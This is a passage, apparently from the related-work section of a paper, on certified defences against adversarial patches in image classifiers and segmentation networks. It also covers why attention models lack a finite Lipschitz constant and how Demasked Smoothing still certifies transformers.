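New certified defences against patches have mostly been for classifiers. MRCert can certify images that already contain a patch, and *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) deals with traffic signs. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) comes somewhat closer to segmentation because its classifiers can give an image several labels, but they don't locate those labels in the image. Massena and colleagues also mention formal verification of segmentation networks against patches, which checks a network's computations directly, but they note that it doesn't scale to large networks and high-resolution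 images.

Massena and colleagues left attention-based models out of their work because standard attention has no finite $L$. Depending on the tokens, the same small change in the input can alter the output by an arbitrarily large amount. Demasked Smoothing can certify transformers because its proof doesn't require a finite $L$.
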